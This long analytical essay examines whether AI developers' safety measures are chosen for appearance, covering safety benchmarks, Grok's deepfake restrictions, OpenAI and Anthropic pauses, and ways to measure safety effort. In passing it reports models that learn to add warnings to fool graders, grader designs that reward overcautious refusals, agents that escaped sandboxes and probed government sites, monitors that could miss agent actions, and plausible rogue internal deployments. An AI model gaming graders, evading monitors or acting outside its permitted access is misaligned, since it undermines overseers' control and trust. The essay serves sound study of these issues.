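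AI graders can also make mistakes. Kumari reports that, according to Anthropic, a grader may prefer longer answers, favour models from its own developer, or pass a harmful answer because it contains a safety warning. A model might therefore learn to add warnings while still including the dangerous content. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty.

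Developers may have used refusal rates because refusals are easy to count, so this advice is not an admission that they did so to impress people. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already called many sets of tests limited indicators of safety. The advice does benefit Anthropic in one way, because a developer that questions refusal rates can answer critics who say its models refuse too little. But the recommended tests are harder to pass, which makes it unlikely that the advice was meant to win easy praise.

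### Safety scores that track general ability

Developers often publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. These scores are convenient for customers and journalists. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that benchmarks are the only kind of test that lets people compare numbers across companies and over time. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's published tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

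Developers can also choose from many safety benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. A company could therefore publish only its favorable results.

A more basic problem is that a safety score may rise just because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, looked for this in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into a single ability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by ability and by each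 safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no consistent relation and −100% the reverse order.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
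| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get forbidden help | −31% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like additional ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with ability or with the computing power used in training. A developer could train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety without doing any separate safety work.

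Developers can sometimes measure safety better without running a new test. One example is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Scores from one common formula, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because the formula also rewards a model for getting more answers right. Scores from another formula, which isolates the error in the model's confidence, had a correlation of only 20% on the same questions. A developer that wants to show progress on calibration can therefore switch to the second formula.

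A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. A person who relies on a chatbot for medical facts benefits when it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. A correlation of 80% between two rankings also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so models of similar ability can still differ in safety. The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to make correlations higher than they would be among a few leading models. Ren and colleagues recommend focusing safety research on problems that making models larger won't solve, which is a reasonable way to allocate effort even if the other problems matter.

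Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with ability does not show that a test is good either. A test marked at random would not correlate with ability and would measure nothing.

Ren and colleagues write that companies report safety scores that correlate with ability in order to appear responsible, especially under public pressure. As an example, they cite Google DeepMind, which used one part of a benchmark on social bias as a safety measure. That part has a correlation of 77% with ability, and its creators had presented it as a check on reading comprehension. The example shows that DeepMind used an unsuitable measure, but it doesn't show why, because the study tested correlations and did not examine motives. DeepMind's staff may have wanted a good headline, or they may have run the whole benchmark because that was usual.

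Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on what a benchmark measures. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents, models that take actions with software tools, would choose harmful tools. The correlation between safety and general ability was only about 10%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most likely to choose harmful tools. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on tests of what models know correlate more strongly with general ability than scores on some tests of how they behave.

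*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a customer might have chosen a different model depending on which safety score they used. With only seven models, higher scores on one benchmark had appeared to go with lower scores on another, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%, so conclusions drawn from only a few products may be unreliable.

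In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The score, called F1, balances the share of unsafe cases a model catches against the share of its alarms that are right. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, the program catches all of them and is right a share p of the time, so it scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.69 when p is about 53%. Ranking this program above models that at least attempt to tell the cases apart could encourage developers to build overcautious models.

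### Grok's image restrictions

The clearest recent example of a restriction that followed a scandal comes from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Around the end of 2025, people used Grok on the social network X to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualized images. O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, cites an estimate from a later lawsuit that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in ten days, including about 23,000 of children. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which belong to the same group of companies.

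On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It limited image generation to paying subscribers and blocked users from creating such images in countries where they are illegal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The British media regulator, Ofcom, had just opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of global revenue. Ofcom called the change a welcome development, and the British government claimed vindication.

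Reporters soon found large gaps in the restriction. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that the Guardian's journalists could still get such content from Grok's separate app and post it on X, with no sign that anyone was moderating it. X had not specified in its announcement whether the restriction covered that app.

Reuters ran a more systematic test with nine journalists, who used photographs of themselves and colleagues and often told Grok that the person had not consented. Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance with samples this small, and Reuters said it couldn't tell what had caused it. Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualized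 images, but the chatbot still made them in private. When Reuters sent detailed questions, xAI replied only with a stock message accusing the established media of lying.

In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). If the images predated the January filter, their presence would not prove that the filter had failed, only that old images had not been removed. However, guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly. SpaceX, by then the parent company, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

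A stronger safeguard was evidently possible, since Reuters found that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently declined similar requests. The reports don't show what xAI would have had to do to match them, or how many harmless edits the new rules blocked, such as changes to someone's own beach photographs. Still, few people would lose anything important if a chatbot refused to make an undressed image of a stranger who had objected.

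xAI reduced the output that everyone could see more than the output that only the user could see, which fits a concern with appearances. But starting with public posts could also have been a sensible first step, because an image posted under someone's photograph, where friends and colleagues may find it, can do more harm than one that stays private. The block on illegal images in particular countries also suggests concern about the law rather than about reputation. On this evidence, the safeguard clearly underperformed, and a reputational motive is plausible but unproven.

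Reputation may even have encouraged xAI to have weaker safeguards before the scandal. O'Shei accuses the company of removing controls to increase use and market its models as rebellious. If that is right, some of Grok's users admired it for the lack of caution that regulators objected to, and the January announcement had to satisfy both groups.

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images. Both are Democrats, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states allege the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and that Oregon argues that offering the product with inadequate protection was itself unlawful. The courts have not yet ruled. If the cases go ahead, the states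 may obtain internal messages about what staff expected the January restrictions to achieve and why the separate app was treated differently.

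## Pauses, delays and the dispute over their motives

Anyone can test a chatbot's safeguards, but outsiders usually know of a pause in training only because the company has announced it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays in 2026. People disagree about how much these achieved and why the companies chose them.

### What OpenAI paused

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed its first slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's frontier safety policy. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI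 continued smaller training runs and tests, and gave safety research priority in moving to newly secured systems.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave a figure only for monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI announced the slowdown a week after Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that AI companies stop development, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The company would not say exactly when the slowdown began. Political pressure can't explain the whole slowdown, since OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in.

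A second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon may have dated the announcement rather than the pause, which shows how much outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish and when.

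During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses before resuming. The highly visible pause made time for the kind of dull security work that the safety lead passed over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found other flaws during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

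### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further measures.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).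 It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is reviewing its training data.

The second measure is a waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than existing ones, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help with research on stronger successors. Security and safety research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

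Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) confirms. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has not published a dollar estimate.

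### An estimate of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, estimated a much smaller effect from the training delay. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The figure comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its crucial assumption is that research continues when the training run stops. Staff can keep testing ideas with the AI models they already have, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them.

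Going without a new model for six weeks could set a company's research back by only about two days, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model would have made research 10% faster. Over 42 days without it, the company loses 4.2 days' worth of progress at today's pace. If AI has doubled the pace of research by the time dangerous capabilities are near, the company makes up that loss in 2.1 days.

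The group also modelled waiting periods. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same project's latest model with artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the milestone.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
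| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period achieves more because it applies again to each new model. A developer still gives up much less by waiting than by stopping research, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The figures for waiting periods are based on developers keeping them up throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the 60 to 90 days, Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement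 to a model.

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. The group's views on pausing might incline it to see Anthropic's steps as small, but it called the 14-day wait "non-negligible". If the estimates are roughly right, the measure that made headlines slows AI far less than another in the same essay.

That comparison covers only the delay in capabilities, which was not Anthropic's stated purpose. A thief who copied the weights of a new model would have it at once, so six weeks of security work could be worth more than the delay itself. Anthropic could not have done some of the work by moving the same staff to security and starting training on time. A company has to clean pretraining data before pretraining, and if it trains a model in January but doesn't secure its systems until February, the model is exposed in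 the meantime. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the six weeks went on such work.

Amodei set a more ambitious target in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

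### Caution as a costly signal

Observers may still learn something about a company from a delay that does little directly to improve safety, because the delay may be a costly signal. A costly signal is an action that is informative because taking it requires a sacrifice. For example, rivals take a country's troop movements in a crisis more seriously than a threat, which requires no sacrifice. *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI companies as well as governments. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a rival had released something similar.

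A delay is evidence of care only if a careless developer would be less willing to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for care is worth 10 to any developer. A six-week delay sets a careful developer back by 6, because it can use the time, and a careless one by 15, because it only falls behind. Only the careful developer delays, so observers can tell them apart. But if looking careful were worth 20 to the careless developer, perhaps because it was about to sell shares, it would delay too.

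Most signals are less clear-cut. Suppose observers think a developer is as likely to be careful as careless, and that 80% of careful developers would announce a delay. If 20% of careless developers also would, an announcement raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 80%. If 60% of careless developers would announce one, the chance rises only to 57%.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines costly signals the United States could send to assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are pessimistic about sunk costs, which a country incurs up front whatever it does later. An aggressive country that expects to gain overwhelming power has even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm until then, so it will readily accept such costs. A careless developer might likewise gain more than a careful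 one from keeping regulators away. Anthropic's delay is mostly a sunk cost, since waiting six weeks does not stop the company from rushing afterwards.

Other signals change the sender's later incentives. A public promise does this by making it embarrassing to break one's word. Patell and Guest, following earlier work, call this "tying hands". It fails when breaking the promise is worth more than the lost reputation, as it evidently was when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that a country pays in advance and recovers by behaving well, such as assets it forfeits if it breaks a commitment. A developer could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it began a training run before outside reviewers had approved its security. Even a convincing signal can go out of date, because leaders are replaced and people's aims change as they gain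 power.

A signal is also weak evidence if a company can send it without doing what it signals, a problem that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* calls fakeability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. The company also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, accepts that the company moved something.

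The delay's cost to Anthropic is harder to establish than the delay itself. According to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day. Index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. If investors do reward delays, though, careless developers also have a reason to announce them, and a delay becomes much weaker evidence that a developer is careful.

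### Are the warnings sincere?

Suspicion of commercial motives began before November. In September, when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman were both calling for a slowdown, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies were presenting themselves as the safest investment and using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, said that talk of human extinction distracted from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies were proposing to set the terms of their own audits rather than asking for more oversight from that agency.

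People who suspect a commercial motive for the delay usually point to Anthropic's share sale. The company raised a record $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Amodei's essay followed eleven days later, too late to raise the offer price. Before the sale, the prospectus listed the delay as a risk to the business, which is an unlikely way to promote it. However, a higher share price still benefits the company after listing.

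Tech Trenches makes a better point about publicity. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. That pause lasted more than twice as long as the new delay, but the company described what it had given up only afterwards, in a defensive social media post. The publicity a delay receives is evidently a poor guide to how much the developer sacrifices. The pause also counts in Anthropic's favour, since it suggests that the company will accept a large competitive loss without a publicity campaign.

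Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the theories of a marketing plot "clearly false". Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Experts with no company to promote are worried too. In a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Some employees have also given up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

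This is strong evidence that the executives did not invent the danger to sell shares, but it doesn't establish why they chose particular precautions. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still prefer the precautions that investors like, perhaps without noticing. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, shares the fear but distrusts the response. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's political will. The mathematician Olle Häggström also takes the danger seriously, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

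Amodei says the point of his strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to influence rivals through reputation. In passages of his November essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

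If he is right, a measure must be visible to have its main effect, and the two or three days are irrelevant. Suppose a hidden measure prevents ten units of harm at one company, while a visible one prevents six but leads two rivals to do the same. The visible one then prevents 18 in total. This argument can justify choosing the filter over the security work, and it gives a developer a respectable reason to do something that also makes it look good. The argument depends on rivals copying the measure itself as well as the announcement.

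The evidence on copying is mixed. After the September essay, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit independent evaluators, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But OpenAI had moved first on pauses, and it is too early to know whether anyone will adopt the 14-day wait. Zvi also doubts the recruits' testimony, because people who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants praised. Rivals may then overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. He adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and that doing so encourages others to race as well.

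### A limit based on text prediction

Developers could tell more easily whether a rival had really slowed down if they agreed on a measure of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He wanted to base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that shared standards would protect cautious developers from falling behind, and that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

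Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. If a model gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set level without better safeguards.

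The measure is attractive because it is a single number, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer, and OpenAI published its own record despite regarding the figures as commercially sensitive. However, outsiders cannot verify those figures, which come from the company's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays from TechCrunch. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

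Developers might also game a limit of this kind. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 50. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has one of 16, because 4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰. A developer near the limit could therefore make its model look much less advanced by using longer tokens. Measuring perplexity per character would fix that, but developers would still have an incentive to seek progress elsewhere. A developer at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make it better at writing software or breaking into computers, while its perplexity stayed the same.

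## How to detect a gap between visible caution and actual safety

An outsider who suspects a developer of choosing a safety measure for show needs to find out whether the measure prevents less harm than an alternative of equal cost, and whether the developer would choose differently if fewer people could see the choice or if it carried less blame. Only the second question bears on whether reputation caused the choice.

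### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with no safeguards would have 100 incidents a year. Measure A, an announced filter, would cut them to 90. Measure B, unglamorous security work at the same cost, would cut them to 60. Choosing A would then leave an effectiveness gap of 30 incidents a year. Now suppose a company tells some of its teams that it will publish their choice between A and B, and tells the others that it won't.

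| | Choices published | Choices not published |
|---|---|---|
| Teams choosing A | 70% | 40% |
| Teams choosing B | 30% | 60% |
| Average incidents per system | 81 | 72 |

Publicity accounts for 30 percentage points of the choices of A and an average of nine extra incidents per system. But the teams that worked in private would also have had fewer incidents, only 60, if they had all chosen B. Ending publication would remove nine of the 21 excess incidents. The other twelve might come from misjudgment, habit, or a wish to impress a boss who sees the choice whether or not it is published.

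The company should pick at random the teams whose choices it will publish, and tell all the teams before they choose. If teams could volunteer, those that make public chatbots might be keener to publish and have more use for filters. That alone could produce the 70% and the 40%, even if nobody cared about reputation. Picking at random tends to spread such differences evenly, provided there are enough teams. The margin of error on the 30-point gap is about 13 points either way with 100 teams in each group, but about 42 with ten, so a result from the smaller groups could easily be luck.

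A fair comparison of incident figures requires a separate coin toss to decide which teams use A and which use B. If teams picked their own measures, those that chose B may have had fewer incidents because they were more skilled or less attractive to attackers. If B includes better logs, it will also reveal incidents that teams with A never notice, so the real gap will be larger than 30. Severity matters too, since a single theft of a model's weights could do more harm than 30 minor incidents.

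Even with perfect randomization, publicity could change choices for reasons other than reputation. A published account of security work might help attackers, which is a good reason to avoid B. Rivals might copy a published filter, as Amodei hopes. The company could check for these effects by publishing a third group's choices without naming the teams. Attackers and rivals would learn just as much, so if fewer unnamed teams than named teams chose A, the likely reason would be the named teams' concern for their own standing. This comparison would not isolate concern for the company's reputation, which would be at stake in both groups.

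The basketball rule on heaves and the study of military patients who could not sue both addressed the motive question by changing who bore the blame. No published study of AI developers appears to have done this. Current methods mostly address the effectiveness question, and they differ in whether they measure what a company has written down, the people and money it commits, or the harm prevented.

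### Scoring what companies publish

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

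Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies average about 17%.) Companies did best on watermarks and other ways of showing that AI made a picture or recording, with an average of 92%.

That looks like what one would expect if companies favoured visible measures, but the scoring method alone could produce the same pattern. Many companies earned the watermark points without doing anything because they make no audio or image models, though the eight that do still averaged 84%. More importantly, the method counts only work that companies have described publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that silence about security can be prudent, but add that at least one company had disclosed something on each security indicator, so the others could probably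 say more.

These scores are based on documents, so a company got a point if the search found an adequate one, even if its other actions undercut the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even documents are hard to score, and two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgments before they discussed them.

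The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert opinion. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without preventing any more harm.

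A low grade can therefore reflect poor safety, silence or both. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The Index still relies mostly on documents, with some evidence of effort and of how models behave in tests.

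METR's comparison of twelve frontier safety policies is narrower and easier to check because it records only which of nine elements each policy contains. Google DeepMind's policy had all nine and xAI's had six. Seven months later, the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C and xAI's a D, so a policy can contain every element and still get a middling grade from experts.

Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development. These included Anthropic's, but the company dropped its general commitment to pause within three months of the comparison. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Comparing successive versions of a policy is an easy way to find such changes, but it can't establish whether the old promise would have prevented any harm.

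### Counting safety staff

Headcount and spending are harder to fake than documents. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. The companies had declined to supply figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai interpreted safety work generously, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts.

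OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its main teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff left out many people whose daily job is reducing risk. It has a point, since an engineer who restricts access to model weights may have "infrastructure" in their job title. A company that wanted to settle the matter could publish its own count and say whom it included.

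Estimates of the share of people working on AI safety depend heavily on how safety work is defined. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work towards artificial general intelligence. By that count, the first group is less than 1% the size of the second.

Both figures are rough measures of effort. Neither shows how the effort is divided, which matters more here than the total. The 373 people could all be building filters or all be doing security work. Effort is also a poor guide to harm prevented, because small teams sometimes achieve a great deal. One complaint in the Mint column is that one person wrote most of Anthropic's "Constitution", the guidelines for how its model Claude should behave. But according to the same column, a core team of about a dozen did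 most of the protein research that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize.

The computing power used for safety research might be a better measure, because a company already tracks it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research when it announced a new team to lead that work, and it dissolved the team within a year. Outsiders could not tell how much of that computing power the team received, because only OpenAI could see the usage data.

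### Evaluators with employee-like access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside organization, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have made one very hard to stop.

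That is a judgment about whether safeguards would work, so it comes closer to measuring harm prevented than a grade based on documents does, though it is still a forecast. The access seems to have helped. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could remove private information about itself. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them. Those comparisons would help people judge which company spends its safety budget well.

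Anthropic has since gone further. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes and can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

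Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

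On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

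The rule about conversations matters for judging a company's motives because staff are most likely to know why it chose a measure, but they have to feel safe talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

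None of these arrangements seems designed to find out why a developer chose one safeguard over another. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. Evaluators might also change the behaviour they observe. Once skilled outsiders can see a company's security work, the company can get credit for it and has less reason to neglect it. That would be good for safety, but measuring the change would require records from before the evaluators arrived.

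### Rare disasters, selective disclosure and scores as targets

The worst incidents are too rare for their counts to show whether a safety measure works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance each year of losing its model weights to a thief, and that measure B halves this. Over ten years, ten companies would expect two thefts in total without B and one with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

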